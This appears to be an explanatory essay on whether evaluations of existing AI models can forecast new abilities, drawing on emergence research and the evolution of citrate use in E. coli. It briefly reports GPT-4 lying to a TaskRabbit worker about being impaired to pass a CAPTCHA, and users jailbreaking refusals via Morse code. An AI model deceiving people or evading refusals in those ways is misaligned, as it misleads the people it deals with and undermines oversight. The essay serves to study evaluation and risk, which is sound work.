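# Anticipating New Capabilities in New Generations of AI Models

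## What capability evaluations measure and what a forecast needs

A capability evaluation tests, under stated conditions, whether and how reliably an artificial intelligence model can do something, such as write a working program or find a flaw in a computer's defences. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and independent testing groups run them too. These tests require an existing model, but developers and regulators also have to make decisions about models that nobody has trained yet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on "emergent" abilities (roughly, those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones) that language models sometimes have abilities their developers did not predict. Whether tests on existing models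 can give advance warning of such abilities is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how models are developed and what a test result means.

### How a language model comes about

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the function on a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the function would assign a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

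Developers measure progress at this stage by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is about 1.39 when that probability is one quarter and about 0.11 when it is nine tenths. The loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, and researchers fit formulas known as scaling laws to the decline. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer who knows it precisely still has to test the model to learn whether it can add three-digit numbers.

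The random starting point of a training run is called its seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different parameters. Because runs are long, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Evaluators can test a checkpoint just as they would test the finished model.

A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than following instructions. Post-training mostly fixes this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model it released in March 2023, describes the method. Human trainers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate those answers. Trainers also ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers now also apply reinforcement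 learning to tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

Deployment comes last and has its own stages. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) separates research in sealed-off computing environments from internal deployment, where employees use the model for practical work, and from external deployment to customers. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In most serious uses the model also has a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A model on its own only produces text, but a harness can run a program contained in that text and feed the result back to the model.

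A model generation is a model or family of models that differs substantially from its predecessors in scale, data or training method. GPT-4 was a new generation relative to GPT-3, but a version of GPT-4 with stricter refusals belonged to the same generation as the original GPT-4.

### Inside an evaluation

A programming test might have 100 problems, each describing a short Python function for the model to write. The evaluator picks a harness, which may present only the problem or also let the model run and correct its code. The evaluator also decides how many attempts to allow, then runs each finished function against a set of checks. If the model solves 60 problems on the first attempt, its score is 60%.

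Each of those choices affects the score. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts. With a single attempt it will almost certainly fail, but with 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The single attempt is a fair guide to what an ordinary user gets, and the 50 attempts come closer to the best the model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for using a few long, realistic tasks to measure that best performance, because if the model runs into a CAPTCHA or a broken server that has nothing to do with the skill under test, a person can step in on a few tasks but not on hundreds of benchmark problems.

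A benchmark score of 60% supports only the prediction that the model will perform similarly on other questions from the same set, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. With only 100 problems, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. Concluding that the model "can program" requires a further inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that people present benchmark results as measurements when they are inferences, because treating a score as evidence of a capability already assumes some theory of what that capability is. They found that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. The inference can also overstate the model's ability, because benchmark problems tend to resemble the well-defined tasks that suit reinforcement learning, while real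 work is underspecified and messy.

### Capability and behaviour

An evaluator observes a model's behaviour, which is what the model did in one setting. Its capability is what it can do when someone prompts, trains and equips it to do well. The two can differ widely, as OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-4 shows. OpenAI had fine-tuned the early version to follow instructions, and the launch version to be helpful and harmless as well. When asked for websites that sell unlicensed guns, the early version listed some and the launch version refused.

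OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning can modify a model's behaviour, but that the fundamental capabilities of the pretrained model "remain latent". Users reached them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals. In some circumstances, GPT-4 let users generate images from requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English. OpenAI reports that it cut GPT-4's tendency to answer disallowed requests by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, but this doesn't show that the model lost the ability to answer them.

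This matters for prediction because a behaviour that no earlier model displayed can arise in two ways. The new model may have an ability that earlier models lacked, or it may do, unprompted, something that they could have done but did not.

### Presence and absence

Success on an evaluation tells evaluators much more about a model's capabilities than failure does. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank CFG, gives an example. Suppose you run a hundred tests to prove that a model is incapable of lying. A single lie would be strong evidence that it can lie, but if it never lies, you have proved only that it did not lie in those hundred scenarios.

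If the hundred scenarios were a random sample of the conversations the model will have, finding no lies would make a lying rate above 3% unlikely, because a model that lied 3% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of passing. But a model that lies once in ten thousand conversations would pass the same test 99 times out of 100 and still tell about a hundred lies in a million conversations. Scenarios that testers invent are also not a random sample of what users will do.

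CSET states the general rule: evaluations are "generally only able to show the presence of a capability, not its absence." Barnett and Thiergart put it in terms of a lower bound. A success establishes the least that a model can do, and leaves open how much more it can do. By October 2026 the point was familiar enough for *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) to call it a commonplace. The usual explanation is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools or fine-tuning failed to bring out an ability that the model had. (Success needs some care too. It proves that the model did this task under these conditions, and how much more it proves is the inference that Jo and Wilson worry about.)

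One set of experiments on GPT-4 illustrates both halves of the rule. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to test whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. ARC built a simple loop that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. This one exchange is enough to show that GPT-4 could produce a lie that helped it complete a task.

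ARC found the model ineffective at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources, and OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of this. The "probably" was warranted because ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task and had not tested the final version, which could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need experiments with both fine-tuning and the final version.

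Negative results can also be inconclusive. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news article, reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explained in February 2026 that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one with certainty. The same difficulty affects any claim that an ability is new, because the evidence that earlier models lacked the ability is that they failed tests for it.

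### Describing a model and forecasting the next

Evaluators use the same tests for two purposes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists several aims of evaluation, including quantifying what a system can do and predicting future behaviour, such as whether upcoming models could lead to catastrophic harm. A test that measures current capabilities well may be useless for prediction.

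Safety reports usually describe existing models and don't forecast what later ones will do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report and the review make claims only for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applies to the later Claude Mythos Preview. The year before, by contrast, Anthropic had argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also held for future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That is a forecast, and it holds only if nothing important changes within the scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

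OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of Python problems much like the example above, both to measure the finished GPT-4 and to forecast its performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems, which the company extrapolated from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. This works when the smaller models solve some of the problems some of the time, but not when they solve none, because then there is no trend to extend.

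A checkable forecast must describe an event precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened, and give a probability and a date or scale of model by which it should happen. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, comes close by estimating that Anthropic's Mythos model has a time horizon of around 6 hours at 80% success. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The estimate specifies a model, a measure and a value. A fully scorable version might give a 70% probability that METR publishes a figure of at least 6 hours by the end of the year.

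The Brier score is a standard way to score such a forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

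Forecasts of roughly this kind have had mixed results. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions with money at stake. According to CSET, researchers in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but their predictions a year later were much more accurate. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher reviews forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January. A month later, the software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

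Forecasts of new abilities also need a count of misses, where an ability appears without a warning, and false alarms, where an ability does not appear despite a warning. If an evaluator issues ten warnings and five new abilities appear, four of which were among the ten, the record is one miss and six false alarms. Both counts are necessary because an evaluator could avoid every miss by warning of everything, or every false alarm by never warning.

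Neither is easy to obtain. Counting misses requires a list of the abilities that appeared, including any that nobody thought to test for. To count false alarms, evaluators must prove that an ability is absent, which evaluations can rarely do, so the model may have some of those six abilities even though nobody has brought them out yet.

### Why developers need advance notice

Safeguards take time to build, so a warning is of little use without lead time, the period between the warning and when the ability appears. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a system with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A system with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. A developer that tested only the finished model would learn too late that it had needed safeguards during development.

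*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026, preliminary tests of OpenAI's Astra model were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Before reaching a final classification, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Because tests cannot prove that a capability is absent, it is sensible to start precautions when the developer can no longer make a convincing case that it is. This approach still requires a model to test. The same month, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

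Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force in November 2026, lets a forecast alone trigger a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the policy and the company's stock-market filings, explains that one way to meet the threshold for automated research is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. This means that one year brings as much progress as two would have at baseline, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. The policy includes "expect" because by the time benchmark results show a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is already over. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

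On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the one to investors was a forecast that went beyond the released model. But the forecast is too vague to score. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

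## What makes an ability new

On three-digit addition, a language model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this a striking example of a sudden breakthrough. But addition could be counted as new in either the largest model or the middle one, which could already do it a little. Scoring a forecast of new abilities requires a rule for such cases. Most researchers start from the idea of emergence, borrowed from physics.

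### More is different

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same few laws govern all ordinary matter but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out everything else. Large collections of particles have properties that physicists would not find by simply extrapolating from a few particles. Physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it.

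In one of his examples, a difference in size becomes a difference in kind. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that flips inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it keeps its left- or right-handed form. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the permanent handedness is new. A chemist who knew the trend among the small molecules might have guessed what would happen in the large ones, but the order behind superconductivity was "of an entirely unexpected kind".

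Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the forecasting competitions on language models, applied the idea to AI in a 2022 blog post. He defined emergence, as CSET quotes him, as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". The change need not be sudden, but the definition implies that developers who only enlarge a model may get something they did not design.

### The usual definition

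In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Most researchers now use this definition. As scale increases, measured mainly by the computation used in training, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above that level. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

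CSET notes that the one-sentence definition omits suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Applying the definition literally is like calling a professional basketball player's skills emergent because he lacked them at age five. The paper treats unpredictability as a consequence, because if every small model performs at chance, extrapolating from their results predicts that larger models will too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the definition but notes that the suddenness of the jumps is disputed, since much depends on how evaluators score the answers.

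Defining a new ability as one that smaller models lack is also a problem, because models differ in more than scale. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while Google's PaLM beat chance with only 62 billion. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and a different training method led human raters to prefer a model with 1.3 billion over much larger ones. So small models may lack an ability only because nobody has yet found a way to train them to have it.

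Other researchers use the word "emergent" for different things. Rogers and Luccioni, in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four distinct uses of "emergent properties". One of them makes newness depend on what the developers knew rather than on the model, so a property counts as emergent even if the model was explicitly trained for it, provided that the developers did not know this.

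### A stricter test

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that even a steep rise in a score is insufficient evidence of emergence. In complexity science, their field, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description is enough to predict it, whether or not there is a jump. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure and mass, without following individual molecules. The bulk description "screens off" the molecules, meaning that once the engineer has it, molecular details add nothing useful to the prediction.

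They sort the claims about language models into three types:

- a capability improves sharply as the model or its training data grows;
- a model has a capability that nobody specifically trained it to have;
- a model trained only to predict tokens has formed an internal "world model", a representation of whatever the tokens describe.

The claims about sharp improvements and untrained capabilities rest on the same assumptions. The capability must be new and general, which excludes memorised answers and shortcuts that work only on the test. Simpler models must lack it, and it must be unexpected given the training data and the model's size. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

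Some researchers claim that AI models form world models, which are internal representations of what their training data describes. In one experiment, researchers trained a model called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board inside it. The experiment didn't involve an increase in scale or a jump in a score, but its result is closer to what complexity scientists mean by emergence. Calling this representation a world model, though, assumes that it is compact and that the model uses it. Another study described what was inside OthelloGPT as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the board representation caused the model's predictions was weak.

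On one account, an ability is new when a small set of variables inside the network explains the behaviour and makes the individual weights irrelevant to predicting it. At least some of five conditions should hold: adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description; a rapid transition does the same; the model compresses its information and exploits the compressed form; it discovers new building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet; or it can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

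A claim of emergence must meet a higher standard for a language model than for water, because training adjusts every parameter individually, using text that is already full of human knowledge. The training may in effect have programmed the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that does nothing useful until someone adds the final control loop. Its performance then jumps, but they would not call the jump emergent.

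Berti and colleagues turn the standard into three experimental questions: whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether tampering with the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit makes the weights irrelevant. Researchers have started to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

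Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes a more generous view of emergence. Researchers completely understand the simple operation each artificial neuron performs, but they still cannot derive what the whole network will do. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth had the same effect as replacing all of them with new random values. This is good evidence that networks are sensitive to small changes. But his argument applies to every ability a network learns, including those whose scores developers forecast accurately, so developers cannot use it to identify which abilities will surprise them.

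The stricter test also fails to identify the abilities that would surprise an evaluator. A program completed at the last moment would fail the test despite being a bad surprise, and an internal reorganisation that improved performance gradually might pass without surprising anyone. Forecasters need a definition based on behaviour that includes, as conditions, the assumptions Krakauer and colleagues identify. An ability is qualitatively new in a model generation if the model performs the task well above chance on examples it has not seen, and no earlier model beats chance under the same conditions and after equal effort at elicitation. By this standard, if the three models that attempted addition had been successive generations, addition would not have been new in the last, because an earlier model's 8% was already well above chance. Random guessing almost never gives the right sum. A finding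 that no earlier model beats chance is provisional, like any negative result.

### Four ways of being new

People also call an ability new when it doesn't meet that definition, which is often reasonable for practical purposes. A program that adds correctly 8% of the time is useless, but one that adds correctly 99.9% of the time can keep a shop's accounts. Such an ability is new in degree, because it has become reliable enough to use.

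An ability is new in composition when a model combines skills that earlier models had separately. For example, a model can break into a network if it can find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it and use a stolen password, and do these in the right order.

An ability is new in mechanism when the model has acquired an internal procedure that its predecessors lacked. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of this kind of change, although a new procedure does not necessarily meet their whole standard. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a case in which copying learned patterns of attention (which preceding tokens the model draws on) into an earlier checkpoint produced an ability before it would have arisen naturally.

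Finally, an ability can be new in setting, when the same model gets better tools, a longer run or other agents to work with. Berti and colleagues describe shared conventions arising spontaneously in groups of language-model agents, which a test of one agent alone could not have shown.

A score rarely shows which of these changes has happened. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds at 73% of them. All four kinds of change could have contributed to that increase.

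### Hard cases

Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematical word problems this beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Suppose that such a model had failed these problems for a year before anyone tried the technique. Its first success would look like a new ability, even though only the prompt had changed. If the same effort had gone into eliciting the ability from the start, it would have been found as soon as the model was trained. The large model does differ from smaller ones, however, because writing out the steps did not help them. The smaller models may have made too many mistakes to complete a series of steps correctly, which would make the large model's ability a new combination of existing skills. Or they may have lacked an internal procedure for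 using their own intermediate results. The scores do not distinguish these explanations.

The first completion of a long task is hard to classify as either a new ability or an improvement on an old one. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

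Suppose that every step is equally difficult and that the first failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete all 32 about once in 29 attempts (0.9^32 ≈ 0.034), and one that succeeds at 96.3% will complete them about three times in ten. A modest gain in reliability would be enough to produce the first completion, without any new skill. But under the same assumptions, a model averaging 16 steps should finish about one attempt in five, and no model before Mythos Preview had finished. The steps may therefore not have been equally difficult, and Opus 4.6 may have got stuck at particular ones. If so, not every step was already possible, and Mythos Preview added more than composition.

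The setting matters here too, since AISI plots steps completed against tokens used. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the task in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI concludes that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

A memorised answer can also be mistaken for a new ability. Larger models can store more of their training text, so a score might jump when a model becomes large enough to remember the answers to a published test. This is a problem when testing addition, but not when asking for the capital of Mongolia, where remembering the answer is the ability being tested. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model's training text could include a good share of their sums. There are about 8 quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a model that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs must be doing something other than recalling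 the sums. The definition excludes memorised answers in principle by requiring unseen examples. But as Krakauer and colleagues observe, outsiders typically do not know what the training data contained, and researchers have later found that several supposedly emergent abilities lack generality.

### The argument against prediction

The case against predicting new behaviours from evaluations has three premises and a conclusion, which is usually counted as its fourth:

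1. An evaluation scores only behaviours that someone has specified.
2. Earlier models score zero on a truly new behaviour.
3. A row of zeros says nothing about when the score will rise.
4. So evaluations of earlier models cannot predict the behaviour.

("Zero" here means the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on a question with four options.)

The premise about specified behaviours has much in its favour. As CSET puts it, people cannot predict capabilities that they did not think to measure. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer complain in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that benchmarks keep multiplying while researchers still cannot explain what behaviours the models exhibit. But people can specify a behaviour before any model displays it. Novelty in composition shows this best, since AISI could write down all 32 steps of The Last Ones without waiting for a model to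 complete them. Novelty in setting challenges the premise in a different way, because testers can give an existing model new tools and read everything it does, including things they have no score for. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, for example, appeared during a test of something else.

Novelty in degree conflicts most directly with the premise that earlier models score zero, since the smaller models that attempted addition scored 1% and 8%. Composition also weakens the premise, because Opus 4.6 had never completed The Last Ones but got halfway on average. A defender can reply that these abilities were not truly new, since earlier models showed traces of them. That reply makes the premise true by definition, but it limits the argument to abilities that leave no trace in earlier models on any measure, and how many of those exist is an empirical question.

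The Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, provides a historical example for the premise about a row of zeros. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance once Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's results had been compatible with either a design problem or insufficient scale, and its developers leaned towards the wrong explanation.

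A new mechanism can affect this premise in two opposite ways. If an ability depends on a procedure that earlier models lack entirely, their outputs may stay at chance until the procedure is complete. But the procedure may have parts that researchers can detect sooner, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports using one such precursor to forecast when an ability would appear in small models. This doesn't refute the premise, because the forecast used more than a series of zero scores. It does show that the argument needs a further assumption, that tests of earlier models can provide only the score on the new behaviour itself. If scores on component skills or measurements of internal structure also provide information about that behaviour, the conclusion can be false even when all three premises are true.

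## How new traits arise in biological evolution

Evolutionary biologists also disagree about what counts as new, because almost any new organ or ability is made mostly from materials that the organism's ancestors already had. Mutations, which are random changes in DNA, create inherited differences between individuals, and natural selection spreads the differences whose carriers leave more offspring. This easily explains how a horn gets longer over many generations, but it is harder to see how a horn arises in a lineage that never had one, and biologists dispute whether that needs a separate explanation.

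### Novelty and innovation

Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, defines a novelty as a newly individuated character, meaning a distinct feature of the organism that ancestral species did not have. The feather is a novelty, but a new kind of feather is not, because all kinds of feather are states of one character, just as a single gene can exist in several versions.

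Erwin also borrows the economist Joseph Schumpeter's distinction between novelty and innovation. A novelty becomes an innovation when it affects other species so much that removing the organisms that have it would noticeably change how the ecosystem works. Grasses, for example, had appeared and split into their major groups at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread, but they had little effect on other species during that time. Sediments from the period contain tiny silica bodies (phytoliths) of types that only grasses make, so the delay is not just a gap in the fossil record.

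Such delays are common enough to have a name, macroevolutionary lags. Jablonski (2017) groups the explanations for them in *Approaches to Macroevolution*. Some lags are only apparent, because fossils are missing or because exponential growth starts slowly. In others, the trait had little effect until the lineage evolved further traits or its surroundings changed, as when a mass extinction removed competitors. Warm-bloodedness should have brought immediate benefits, but the fossil record indicates a long delay. Flamingos and anteaters have striking traits that never led to many species. A biologist who examined only a trait would often misjudge its consequences.

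### Structures without an ancestor

Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner proposed a stricter definition of a novelty, as a structure with no homologous counterpart in the ancestral species. Two structures are homologous if they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a human arm look different and do different jobs, but they are homologous. The wing is a modified forelimb, so it isn't a novelty under this definition, whereas a bone in a place where the ancestors had none would be.

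Peterson and Müller (2016), in *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo*, defend the idea behind this test but count more traits as novel. They include the narwhal's tusk, even though it is a canine tooth and so has an obvious counterpart in the narwhal's ancestors. The tusk grows in a spiral, which keeps it straight as it gets very long, and they count it because the tooth now varies in a way that was previously impossible. They concede that this earlier impossibility can be hard to prove. They also count extra copies of existing parts, such as the additional toes of some Maine Coon cats, which Müller and Wagner's original version excluded. Other biologists have objected to the whole project. Some found the original test too restrictive, and one argued that novelty is essentially another word for variation.

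The cats help explain why the dispute has lasted. According to one model, many small influences add up in the cells of the developing paw, and extra toes form when the total passes certain thresholds. A single-letter change in the cat's DNA can produce from one to eight extra toes. Biologists see continuous variation if they measure the cells, but something appearing from nothing if they count toes. Peterson and Müller therefore advise against using novelty at one level to establish novelty at another, since a new organ can form without a new gene, and a new gene may not produce one. Jablonski also thinks that current knowledge of development makes any simple definition difficult. The definitions are still useful if biologists specify whether they are calling a gene, a structure or an ability new.

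Defining novelty by usefulness would not settle what counts as new either. Natural selection cannot favour a structure before it exists, so a new structure is unlikely to be well suited to anything when it first appears.

### Old parts in new uses

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term exaptation in 1982 for a feature that now serves a purpose other than the one selection shaped it for. Feathers are the usual example. Velociraptor evidently had them on its forearms but was far too large to fly, so feathers must have had other uses. Exaptation also happens at the molecular level. Proteins called cadherins help animal cells stick together, but Peterson and Müller note that they had different functions in single-celled organisms.

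*Evolution and Tinkering*, a 1977 essay by the French biologist François Jacob, compares evolution to a tinkerer who makes do with whatever is lying around, whereas an engineer works to a plan and obtains suitable materials. One of Jacob's examples is the lung, which began as a piece of the oesophagus. If he was right, biologists cannot predict whether or how a trait will arise just from knowing what it would be good for. They would also need to know what parts the lineage already has, most of which have no obvious connection with the future trait.

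Biologists have to reconstruct the history of most new traits from fossils and living relatives. In at least one case, though, they had samples from before, during and after the trait evolved.

### Twelve populations and an unused food

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to investigate how much evolution depends on accidents of history (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). Every day, researchers move a sample of each population to a fresh flask of liquid containing a little glucose, which the bacteria use up before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can later revive.

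The liquid also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for every molecule of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1950 recipe, which included citrate to help penicillin kill bacteria in an unrelated procedure, not as food. Later laboratories copied the recipe, although they didn't need that much citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this to identify the species. Its *citT* gene encodes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is active only when oxygen is absent.

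After about 31,000 generations, cells that could grow weakly on citrate appeared in one population. By about 33,000 generations, some 15 years into the experiment, their descendants had become much better at it and dominated the population, which had grown several-fold. In Erwin's terms, the innovation followed the novelty by up to 2,000 generations. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 70,000 generations (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*).

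There were two plausible explanations for this. The ability may have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask, or earlier mutations in this population may have made the ability easier to evolve. To find out, the researchers revived frozen cells from different periods and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, early cells should evolve the ability as often as late ones.

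*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) summarises replays of the population's evolution from 270 clones, each a strain grown from a single cell. Only 13 clones produced citrate users, 17 in total, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. The original ancestor produced none.

The family tree showed that the population had split into three long-lived branches by generation 20,000. In the branch that had produced citrate users in the original experiment, 8 of 37 clones did so again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two branches combined. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had contributed, one before the branches separated, since all three had some potential to evolve citrate use, and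 another in the successful branch, since it had much more.

### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

The researchers divide the trait's evolution into three phases. In potentiation, a lineage accumulates mutations that make it possible for the trait to evolve. In actualization, a specific mutation produces the trait, usually in a weak form. In refinement, natural selection improves the trait through further mutations.

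Actualization was the easiest phase to study. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA 2,933 letters long that includes *citT*, and placed the copy next to the original. This put one copy of *citT* under the control of a neighbouring gene's promoter, the sequence that determines when a cell reads a gene. The neighbouring gene is active in oxygen, so the bacteria now made the transporter when both citrate and oxygen were present. All 33 citrate users that Blount and colleagues screened had the duplication, and none of the 27 non-users did. When they put the new promoter beside *citT* in a clone that could not use citrate, the clone gained the ability. The ability was very weak at first, because the cells did not start to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and in the experiment they would have been moved to a new flask long before that.

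Refinement then made the bacteria better at living on citrate. Some early citrate users had extra copies of the rearranged DNA, up to nine in one clone, and having many copies was enough to produce strong growth in a laboratory test. Another mutation activated *dctA*, a gene for a second transporter. The citrate transporter expels a useful molecule, such as succinate, for each citrate it brings in, and the second transporter recovers it. In 2012 the researchers doubted that the *dctA* mutation had caused the population to expand, but later work concluded that it played a central role. Refinement has limits. When Blount and colleagues evolved citrate users for another 2,500 generations on citrate alone, the populations came to grow faster, but many cells still died.

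Potentiation has been the hardest phase to explain, partly because the trait turned out to require so few mutations. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, report that strains with only the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation can use citrate fully. The ancestor was therefore two mutations away from the complete trait when the experiment began, but one population needed 31,000 generations to acquire the first of them successfully.

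Quandt and colleagues found part of the answer in a mutation that arose before citrate use evolved. *E. coli* releases acetate as waste while it consumes glucose, and eats the acetate afterwards. The mutation, in the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase, first helped the successful lineage feed on acetate. It later helped the first weak citrate users survive, which makes it a case of exaptation in a population that researchers were watching. Once citrate use became strong, the same mutation was harmful, and a series of new mutations reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level.

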